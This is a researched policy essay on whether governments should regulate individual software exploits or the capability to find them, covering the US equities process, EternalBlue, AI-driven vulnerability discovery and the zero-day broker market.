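# Should governments regulate individual software exploits or the capability to find them?

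## From software flaw to attack: where rules can intervene

Most programs contain mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, and some of those mistakes let an outsider read a machine's files, take it over or shut it down. Security researchers, software companies, spy agencies and criminals all look for them. Governments want hospitals and power grids to be safe, but they also run agencies that break into other people's computers. For more than a decade, officials have argued about whether to regulate individual flaws and the code that exploits them, or the tools, know-how and (lately) AI models used to find them. Some people think governments should regulate neither.

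A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. An *exploit* is code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to get a result, such as control of a machine. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them, defines vulnerabilities slightly more broadly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* also counts a bad configuration or an unlucky interaction between two systems that each work properly, so a law about "defective code" would miss some vulnerabilities.

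### The life of one flaw

Suppose a small company sells a program that hospitals use to send X-ray images to one another. In 2015 one of its programmers adds a feature and forgets a check, so that under certain conditions a stranger can fetch files without logging in. Nobody notices. At this stage only a rule about how companies make software can do any good. The European Union has one in the Cyber Resilience Act. Its duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents took effect in September 2026, and makers of digital products must comply in full by December 2027, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. (CERT-EU is the security team for the EU's own institutions.)

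Eleven years later somebody finds the flaw. It might be the company's own tester, an independent researcher, a spy agency, a criminal, or an engineer who has pointed an AI model at the code. Vendors are not the only ones who find vulnerabilities, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A rule that decides what to do with each vulnerability separately cannot affect this step, because officials have no vulnerability to assess yet, but a rule about capability can. For example, a government might require a licence to export the search tool, or an AI developer might let only vetted customers use its strongest model.

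The finder then has to confirm that the flaw is real. This used to be a formality but has become a bottleneck, because AI models sometimes report flaws that do not exist or misjudge how serious they are. In January 2026 the volunteers behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports. In April HackerOne, the largest platform for such rewards, stopped taking submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty programme. CERT-EU attributes both decisions to a flood of AI-generated reports, some good and some worthless. To confirm a flaw, researchers usually make the program misbehave once, in a laboratory, with a small piece of code called a proof of concept. A law that banned exploits outright would probably also ban this code, which finders ordinarily use to convince a vendor that there is something to fix.

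Building a usable exploit is a separate job from proving that a flaw exists. A proof of concept for the hospital program might fetch one dummy file, but a thief wants every patient's records, taken from hundreds of slightly different servers without setting off an alarm. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that building a sophisticated exploit can take human experts days or weeks. Attacking a well-defended target often requires combining several vulnerabilities, so a single one may be worth little.

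So rules can treat finding a flaw and building an exploit differently. An AI developer could let anyone ask its model to look for mistakes in a program but block requests for a working attack. A government could license the sale of exploits and leave research alone. Such rules achieve more when a flaw is harder to turn into an attack. They would do little for the hospital program, because anyone who learns of the missing check is most of the way to using it. They could do much more for a modern phone, where building an exploit takes a lot of work even after someone finds a flaw.

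The finder must now decide what to do with the information and whom else to tell. CERT/CC describes disclosure as repeating those two questions until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". If she tells the company privately and gives it time to repair the program before she publishes, she is practising *coordinated disclosure*. As CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains, the two sides agree on a date, sometimes with CERT/CC as an intermediary, and typically leave the proof of concept out of what they publish to slow down anyone who wants to build an exploit from it. The customary allowance is 90 days, but Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, a post for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, thinks the volume of AI-found flaws is straining that custom. Vendors tend to call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, and finders call it irresponsible to leave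 a flaw unrepaired, so CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure".

She could also sell the flaw. For serious flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse), IAPS judges that the financial incentive is to sell to a broker, a criminal or a state, because the maintainers can offer little or nothing. If the finder works for a spy agency, the agency may want to keep the flaw for its own operations. The United States government uses a procedure called the *equities process* to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it. According to IAPS, China has a pipeline that sends newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state, which either reports them to the developers or keeps them for attacks.

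Item-by-item rules apply at this stage. A statute can require the finder to report the flaw, a review can make the agency justify keeping it secret, and a licensing office can refuse a sale. These rules depend on someone knowing who learned what and when, and the public record is poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. None of the records gave the date the vendor learned of the flaw, and only 15.7% had any dated evidence of a patch. An official could not tell from open sources whether a company had been slow to act.

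### Zero-days, N-days and machines that nobody updates

Until the company learns of it, the hospital flaw is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability its maker does not yet know about. People also use the word for an exploit that relies on one. Definitions vary, and counts of zero-days depend on which one is used. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* separates three meanings each of "zero-day vulnerability", "zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack". The American equities process uses a narrow definition, in which neither the vendor nor the public knows of the vulnerability. Google's analysts count any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, including those the vendor knew about but had not yet fixed.

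*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025, using Google's definition. Among those Google could attribute, commercial spyware companies and their customers accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking. Chinese espionage groups used at least ten, and financially motivated criminals used nine. The count includes only zero-days that somebody detected, and careful attackers with good zero-days try hard to avoid detection.

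Suppose the researcher reports the hospital flaw, and six weeks later the company publishes a repair, or *patch*. From that day the flaw is an *N-day*: public, but not yet repaired on every machine. The patch helps the hospitals, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that Google's researchers had found an AI tool built for this purpose. Attacks can begin within days of disclosure. Early in 2026, an AI agent from the firm Hacktron AI discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of public disclosure and five more within seven, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record.

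Averages are harder to trust. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit a new vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, which would mean that attacks now typically begin before the patch is released. IAPS cites another tally in which the average fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The two 2018 figures differ by a factor of thirteen, presumably because the compilers counted different sets of flaws. The time to exploit has probably fallen, but neither estimate is reliable enough to be the basis for a statutory deadline.

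Some hospitals will install the patch that week, but others have one overworked technician or cannot take the image server offline. CERT-EU puts the usual patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days. In a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems, cited by IAPS, only 15% applied patches monthly or more often; 48% blamed a shortage of staff or expertise and 47% worried about downtime. Some machines are never patched because the vendor has gone out of business or dropped the product, or the owner has accepted the risk. CERT/CC's analysts note that the industry calls these cases "forever days". By now the flaw is public, so rules about secrecy or sale can no longer keep it secret. A government can still press vendors and operators to update faster, pay for the work, or prosecute the people who break in.

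### Why one finding serves both sides

Lawyers and engineers call a thing *dual-use* when it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Vulnerability research is an unusually pure case, because the information a company needs to find and fix a missing check in its program is the same information a thief needs to exploit it, and it can't be split into a harmless part and a harmful part.

The tools are also hard to sort into offensive and defensive. CERT-EU's staff used publicly available AI models to build a system that looks for vulnerabilities in an application, exploits them to prove they are real, and then writes a fix. They ran it on software in everyday use and reported what they found to the maintainers. They estimate that a hostile state or criminal group could build something similar, and may have done so.

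After a flaw is found, attackers and defenders have different work to do. An attacker needs only one exploit that works and can ignore the many that fail. A defender has to check every finding, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get it onto every machine. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the finding alone, or the tool alone, whether an attack or a fix will follow, and has to consider something else, such as who the user is or what they do next.

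### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, reported the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model. Through most of 2025 such findings were reported one at a time or in tens. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software, and in April the company announced that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious ones. Public disclosures then rose steeply. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the CVE list, the public register of vulnerabilities, by 13 November, while another tally had 48,150 for all of 2025. In May Google reported the first confirmed case of a criminal group using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used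 AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group meant to use it on a mass scale, but that its own mistakes probably spoiled the plan. The work also no longer requires an expert. Otto's *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in an add-on used by more than 40,000 websites.

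So far, far more software flaws have been found than attackers have used. Dontje reports that disclosures rose 105% in a year, while the list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew by 37%. Attackers had used only 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. The surge in disclosures has instead strained repair work. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports a suspicion that hurried patching caused them. It also reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, sees signs that the surge has peaked.

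### Three answers

There are three main positions on whether governments should regulate individual exploits or the capability to find them. A government can combine these positions, as the United States now does.

Supporters of *item-by-item rules* want somebody to decide about each vulnerability or exploit separately. The decision might be to require disclosure, let an agency keep it secret for a year, or refuse a licence to sell it. Researchers stay free to look for whatever they like, and the rules apply once they have found something.

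*Capability controls* apply earlier, restricting the tools, knowledge or AI models that people use to find vulnerabilities and build exploits, regardless of the particular flaws involved. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about forty states, has covered certain hacking software since 2013, and in 2026 the US government applied the same idea to AI models.

Those who favour *repair and punishment* would mostly not regulate either the exploits or the tools. They would focus on getting flaws fixed faster, holding vendors and operators accountable for machines they leave vulnerable, and prosecuting people who break in.

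## The case for deciding vulnerability by vulnerability: government equities processes

Suppose the US National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops abroad and breaks codes, finds two flaws. One is the missing check in the hospital program, and the other is in a model of router that a hostile army has bought in bulk and hardly anyone in the United States owns. If the NSA tells the hospital program's maker, it loses little and protects a great many patients. If it tells the router's maker, it protects almost nobody at home and loses a way into the army's network. A law that forced the agency to disclose every flaw, or let it keep every flaw secret, would handle one of these cases badly.

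Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the government published its rules in 2017, made the main argument for judging vulnerabilities one at a time. He thought officials had a duty to weigh each flaw, and he supported keeping some secret because they help agencies catch very capable adversaries who might otherwise go unnoticed (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

The other arguments are more practical. Officials reviewing a known vulnerability can discuss a specific product, the people who use it, and what an intruder would gain, while a regulator who licenses search tools has to guess at all of this for flaws that nobody has found yet. Researchers don't need permission to look for vulnerabilities. And when a decision turns out badly, investigators can find out who made it and why. Joyce emphasized this last point in a White House blog post, arguing that the public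 would trust the process only if the people running it were accountable.

### How the American process works

American officials began designing an equities process in 2008. According to *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, by the Washington privacy group EPIC, one working group recommended it and another, led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), wrote the policy. The policy took effect in February 2010 but had little effect for some years. Ari Schwartz, who handled cybersecurity at the National Security Council until 2015, told a panel covered by The CyberWire that the government took the process seriously only after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. Jason Healey of Columbia University, who reconstructed the history from interviews and official statements in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, reports that President Obama made disclosure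 the default in January 2014.

The U.S. government's rules, now public, are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. An agency must submit any zero-day, as the charter narrowly defines the term, that the government learned of after the process took effect in 2010.

The agency sends a secretariat a description of the vulnerability, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict. Inside Privacy notes that the NSA runs the secretariat. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, which then have five business days to declare an interest and agree or object. If an agency objects, the parties have seven business days to settle the matter before it goes to the Equities Review Board.

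The board meets monthly. Ten departments and agencies have seats: Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the ODNI, Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, and the Office of Management and Budget. Members look for consensus and vote if they can't reach it. An agency can contest the result, which sends the dispute up through the committees of the National Security Council. The vendor has no seat and no right of appeal, and normally doesn't know the case exists.

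An annex to the charter lists the questions members should ask. The defensive questions include how many people use the product, how hard the flaw is to exploit, how likely an adversary is to find it, and how much damage would follow. Others ask how useful the flaw is to spies, police or the military, whether they could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would expose a source. Shorter lists cover relations with industry and foreign governments. Members must also consider whether enough people would install a patch to make up for what attackers would learn from it, which isn't obvious for the hospital program with its one overworked technician.

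Members can take steps short of full disclosure to the vendor, such as circulating safety advice that doesn't reveal the flaw, briefing allies in secret, or limiting how agencies use the flaw. If they choose to disclose it, the agency should normally do so within seven business days. If they withhold it from the vendor, they must review it every year.

Some flaws never reach the board. When a contractor or foreign partner supplies a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, the agreement can limit what the government may reveal. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to open an iPhone belonging to one of the San Bernardino attackers, then explained that it hadn't bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit. Healey thinks the FBI should have told Apple. The FBI's explanation was probably true, which is troubling because an agency can avoid review by paying for the result and declining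 to learn how it was obtained.

The charter also exempts unclassified government-funded research, as well as devices made insecure by bad configuration. Other exceptions are in a classified annex. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Congress learns how many flaws agencies excluded from review, but that number is in a classified report.

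### EternalBlue

The charter became public because the NSA lost some of its tools. Dark Reading (2017) traces the demand for openness to the Shadow Brokers, a group that began leaking NSA exploits in 2016. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. In May, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. NotPetya, a destructive program that used the same exploit, followed in June. The White House later estimated its damage at about $10 billion. The administration published the charter that November, amid growing concern about the hoarding of exploits (The Washington Times, 2017).

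It's hard to see how a board that took the annex seriously could have kept this flaw year after year. Windows runs on a large share of the world's computers, including the government's own, and an attacker could use the flaw to take over a machine remotely. The annex also gives theft little attention. Under its criteria, members are supposed to consider how likely adversaries are to discover a flaw or otherwise learn of it, which covers theft from the NSA only if members choose to read it that way.

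The NSA reportedly did warn Microsoft, but only after it realised that it had lost the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry, so the attackers were using an N-day, a vulnerability that already had a patch. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been exposed in 2017, though some hospitals would no doubt still have been running unpatched computers.

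### What the published figures cover

A 2019 law requires the ODNI to report on the process every year, with an unclassified appendix. One appendix, for fiscal year 2023, is public. Senator Ron Wyden published it as the Biden administration was ending, and no later one appears to have come out. According to the ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered.

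The ten are encouraging because they suggest that the yearly review is more than a formality, and that agencies do sometimes give up a flaw they had wanted to keep. But outsiders can't work out the proportion of flaws disclosed. If the board considered 45 flaws that year, disclosing 39 is a very open record, and if it considered 400, it is a poor one. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, but it gave no total. At a hacker conference in 2016, according to Fortune (2016), Healey asked how many people thought the NSA's stockpile ran to thousands of flaws, or hundreds, or dozens. Hardly anyone picked dozens, and Healey argued that the audience's guesses were far too high. He made that argument ten years ago, before AI models could search for flaws.

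The appendix also reports that the number of the 39 flaws vendors had repaired is unknown, because the intelligence agencies don't collect it, even though the charter tells the disclosing agency to follow up so that the board can judge whether the vendor has done enough. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, keeps such records for a platform through which outsiders report flaws in federal agencies' own systems. The Record (2024) reported that in 2023 the platform received 7,058 submissions, of which 1,094 were valid, and that agencies fixed 872. Agencies can track their own systems more easily than a vendor's customers, but asking a vendor whether it has shipped a patch would take little effort.

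### Britain and China

GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, published its own process in 2018. Like the American process, it starts from a preference for disclosure and includes a review, at least once a year, of the flaws GCHQ keeps secret. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first and passes disagreements up to a board. Above the board is a committee led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, whose main responsibility is protecting computers. The American process gives more government departments a say. A judicial watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the British decisions, which is more outside scrutiny than the American board gets. GCHQ does not publish a yearly count. It also exempts flaws in products that vendors have stopped supporting, and flaws that a foreign partner has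 already assessed and then shared.

China took a different approach in 2021, when it began requiring companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. People who find flaws may not share unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, and they generally may not publish before a patch exists. Late in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of programs, and told its volunteer maintainers abroad. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

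The Chinese rules also work flaw by flaw, and they require vendors to deal with flaws, which the American process can't do. But the state learns of each flaw before users have a patch, and no public test limits its use of the flaw in attacks in the meantime. So it's hard to judge a case-by-case process without knowing who decides and what happens when they can't agree.

### The critics, and what can be said back

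The American process rests on an agreement among the participating agencies. *On VEP*, an article on a Columbia University site, argues that this leaves the process unable to restrain excessive secrecy, and also criticizes the majority vote. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have written the board into law, but Congress did not pass it. Techdirt's *Why The NSA's Vulnerability Equities Process Is A Joke* (2016) argued that the presumption of disclosure gives way whenever an intelligence or police agency raises a security concern. The later charter requires a "demonstrable" and overriding interest to keep a flaw secret, which is a better standard on paper, but outsiders cannot know whether the board applies it.

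Some people on the intelligence side dislike the process for the opposite reason. Lawfare's *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* argues that if intelligence were the only concern, the best policy would usually be to stockpile flaws, use them as long as possible and disclose as few as possible. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to leave the decision to the agency that found the flaw.

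Secrecy about individual flaws is reasonable, since publishing a list of the ones the NSA holds would make them useless to the agency. That argument doesn't justify hiding the totals. An adversary who learned that the board kept 20 flaws last year would not know where to look for any of them, and the government has already published the number it disclosed without any obvious harm. The bought exploits are harder to excuse. The government could refuse to sign contracts that forbid disclosure, but sellers would charge more or go elsewhere, and agencies that rely on vendors for access to phones would lose some of that access. I suspect most of those agencies prefer the present arrangement.

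### Thirty-nine a year

At fiscal 2023's pace of 39 disclosures a year, the government would need almost thirteen years to disclose the 500 or more flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found, and Claude Mythos Preview found thousands. The comparison is a little unfair, because 39 counts only the flaws that agencies disclosed and because most of what AI companies find never reaches the board. A company can tell the maintainer directly, and the charter no longer applies once the maintainer knows.

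The trouble would start if an agency used such a model itself, because ten agencies that meet once a month cannot debate thousands of flaws. They could settle most cases by default, disclosing any flaw that nobody objects to within five days, and the charter's timetable already leans that way. CISA's platform shows that officials can handle thousands of reports when they only have to decide whether each flaw is real. But a board that works by default has mostly stopped judging each flaw on its facts, which was the reason for having it. The volume of findings might also make decisions easier, because an agency has less reason to keep a flaw secret if other people's models are likely to find it soon.

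### When the finder is an AI company

AI developers now make similar decisions about the flaws their models find. When one of Anthropic's models finds a flaw, people check the report before the company sends it to the maintainer, who then normally has 90 days to fix the flaw. Anthropic generally withholds the technical details for up to 45 more days so that users can install the patch. The company also decides who can use the model that found the flaw and whether to tell a government.

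Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, has compared this role to the government's equities process. He now advises Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter, but the comparison is fair. Anthropic doesn't run spies, so it has less reason than the NSA to keep a flaw secret, and it works to a fixed, public deadline. However, it has no board representing other interests, and a hospital would have nobody to appeal to. It also has a product to sell, and a dramatic discovery is good publicity. The deadline is workable only if maintainers can keep up, and most of the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

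### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Late in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. A 90-day deadline was unsuitable for these weaknesses. In a joint statement, the companies wrote that they had promptly reported them to the US government, had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods, but they did not mention the equities process (Anthropic, 2026).

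*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office told the public on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. None of the agencies named the affected algorithms. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that he referred questions about the secrecy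 to the NSA. If the Americans had already assessed the finding before they shared it, GCHQ's exemption would excuse the British from reviewing it themselves.

On 30 November, two days before the American announcement, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. The attack in those papers needs a quantum computer that nobody has built, so publishing it put no one at immediate risk. The unpublished weaknesses, by contrast, affect encryption that people rely on today. Someone might want to decide case by case because a single rule for cryptographic discoveries would have handled at least one of these badly.

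No vendor can fix a weakness in the mathematics, either. Everyone who uses the method is affected and has to replace it, which takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. If a government published the details now, attackers would have them long before most users could switch. Publishing advice while withholding the flaw, one of the intermediate options in the charter, was probably the best choice available.

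The secrecy had drawbacks, though. People who had no details made them up. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online claims that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Bitcoin fell sharply. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The secrecy may not have worked very well either. The maintainer of a respected cryptography library inferred what sort of attack the companies had found from the list of algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove.

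The security researcher Christopher Soghoian, who collected that inference and others, thinks the wrong agency is in charge. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government, and wants independent cryptographers to get briefings they can talk about. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. They have always existed, and only people with access to classified information can say who found them first. If the NSA found them first, the agency with the most to lose from disclosure also ran the secretariat. That possible conflict of interest is a serious flaw in the process whether or not the NSA knew.

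The NSA has since proposed rules that would give it a first look at significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. It is also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and limits on what commercial users can ask AI models to do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at its request. The clearances and limits are capability controls, since they would restrict who may look for weaknesses at all. The first look is closer to China's reporting rule, though it would cover a much narrower subject, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be binding.

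## The zero-day trade and attempts to control it

Governments often want to get into a device but can't do it themselves, as the FBI couldn't with the San Bernardino iPhone. Chatham House (2024) found that many states, including their armed forces and spy agencies, buy the means to break into computers instead of building and maintaining their own. These purchases create a market for exploits, and officials who want to regulate individual exploits could intervene at each sale.

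### What a buyer pays for

Independent researchers, small specialist firms and defence contractors supply the market. Their customers are mostly governments and makers of spyware, which is software that secretly reads a phone's messages or listens through its microphone. Brokers buy from whoever will sell, find a customer and keep a share. They disclose little about their sellers or customers, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes this opacity as a gap in current policy.

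*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes four goods sold in the zero-day trade: the flaw, a working component that uses it, a chain of components that together take over a machine, and lasting access to the target. Each has its own price, but people who quote "the price of a zero-day" often mix them up.

An exploit is also awkward to sell. If the seller explains it well enough to prove that it works, the buyer no longer needs to pay, and a buyer who pays first may get something useless. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who runs Margin Research, a firm in the trade, compares the customer to someone who asks for a rock without specifying which one and can't inspect it before buying. Neither side knows the right price. Charlie Miller, a former NSA employee, wrote in 2007 that he had asked an American agency for $80,000 for a flaw in Linux, and that it agreed so quickly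 that he realised he had asked too little. He ended up with $50,000 because the exploit didn't work reliably on the version the agency cared about.

Most of a zero-day's value comes from exclusivity. An exploitable flaw can be worth millions while few people know of it and almost nothing once everyone does, according to *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* by AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws. Government buyers therefore pay the most but expect the seller to deal with nobody else, avoid certain countries and keep the exploit working, as Ellis notes in a comparison of buyers. They also take the longest to close a deal.

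The best-documented exploit contracts come from the criminal case against Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the American defence company L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the terms, based on court papers. Williams signed a contract worth about $240,000 for the first exploit. The broker generally paid once it had confirmed that the code worked, then paid more if it kept working. In June 2025 he agreed to sell another for $500,000, with $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000, the last due that September. Presumably, then, 40% of the price depended on nobody fixing the flaw that summer. In one deal he also promised at least three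 months of support at $10,000 a month.

### Reading the price lists

Some brokers advertise what they will pay. These were among the highest public offers for taking over a phone remotely:

| Date | Broker | Top advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Zerodium (United States) | $1.5 million, iPhone |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million, Android |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero (Russia) | $20 million, iPhone or Android |
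| April 2024 | Crowdfense (United Arab Emirates) | $5–7 million, iPhone |

These offers are advertisements, and brokers attract attention by naming large sums. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks reported prices by the strength of the evidence. It places the famous offers near the bottom and estimates that brokers have historically paid 30–70% of their advertised maximums. Williams's largest known contract, signed in December 2023, was for $2 million. Prosecutors described that amount as consistent with a public offer Operation Zero made that September.

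A high price can mean that few people have the skill to build the exploit, that the target is well defended, or that the buyer expects the flaw to stay unrepaired for a long time. Ellis's formula takes the expected payoff to a particular buyer and subtracts the costs of finding the flaw and of building and maintaining the exploit, along with the risk that someone else finds the flaw. The price therefore also depends on the buyer's wealth and desperation. Operation Zero raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million in September 2023, more likely because the war in Ukraine had made Western researchers unwilling to sell to Russian buyers than because phones had become much harder to break into.

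So the price of an exploit is a rough gauge of how hard exploits have become to find. Apple's better defences probably contributed to the rise in offers for iPhone exploits between 2016 and 2024, but so did the arrival of more government buyers with more money. The rise is a poor guide to the difficulty of finding flaws in ordinary business software like the hospital program, because nobody would pay millions for those flaws however hard they were to find.

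### Criminal penalties and sanctions

Governments can prosecute people who sell exploits. A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and Zero Day reports that the court later set his total restitution at $11.3 million, though prosecutors had wanted $35 million. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes a US attorney who called exploit brokers "the next wave of international arms dealers". Supporters of criminal penalties have a good case here, because few people can build a first-rate exploit, many of them live in countries with working courts, and seven years in prison is a lot to risk for a few million dollars.

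But Williams already had a lot to lose. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the period, and the contracts brought him more than $1.3 million. He kept selling after he knew the FBI was investigating the thefts. Trenchant had put him in charge of its own inquiry, and it fired another employee for leaking exploits, which that man denies.

Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets. If he had found the same flaws in his spare time, they would have needed another law. A general ban on selling exploits would fill that gap, but it would have to exempt researchers who sell to vendors, contractors who sell to allied governments, and presumably the governments themselves. It would also have to specify what a seller must know to be guilty. Williams's lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker, Operation Zero, would resell to the Russian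 government. That argument was weak because Operation Zero openly advertises to that market, but many sellers deal with more discreet brokers.

Sanctions target buyers by making it illegal to deal with them. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. The five include a firm in the United Arab Emirates that Zelenyuk controls, another broker that operates there and in Uzbekistan, and a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang that has attacked American hospitals. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this was the first enforcement action under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. Anyone in the United States who sells to Operation Zero now breaks the law even if the exploit wasn't stolen, which closes part of the gap for one broker.

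Officials have treated spyware firms similarly. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Israeli company NSO Group in 2021, and the Treasury sanctioned the founder of Intellexa, another spyware maker, in 2024. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected to Intellexa. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors, so a sanctions list is always somewhat out of date. Sanctions also do little to stop a Russian broker who sells to Russian buyers. They mainly deter Western sellers, which is useful because Operation Zero was paying extra to attract them.

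### Licensing and the Pall Mall Process

A government could instead require every broker to hold a licence, check its customers and keep records, as arms dealers do. Export licences for intrusion tools already exist, but they usually apply only when a sale crosses a border. Licensing brokers would cover domestic sales too, and let officials see who was buying exploits before one was used against a target such as a hospital.

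Resale is the main reason to want this. While Williams was still selling to Operation Zero, he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. A larger case came to light in March 2026, when Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones. The Hacker News (2026) reported that since February 2025 the kit had passed from a commercial surveillance operation to a government-backed attacker and then to criminals seeking money. It doesn't work against the newest version of Apple's software, but that doesn't protect people with older phones. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit. That would fit with Williams's thefts, but it doesn't settle how the kit got out.

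The objection to licensing brokers is that they can move to another country. Operation Zero's associates had companies in the Emirates and Uzbekistan, and an honest broker who accepts a licence may lose business to one who doesn't. Lawfare doubts that governments can shape the open market without pushing some of it underground. Badly drafted rules could also catch ordinary security firms, because companies that test a bank's defences use many of the same tools. Licences also would not stop people from giving exploits away. In July, Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, interviewed a researcher who had published more than 30 proofs of concept without warning the vendors first.

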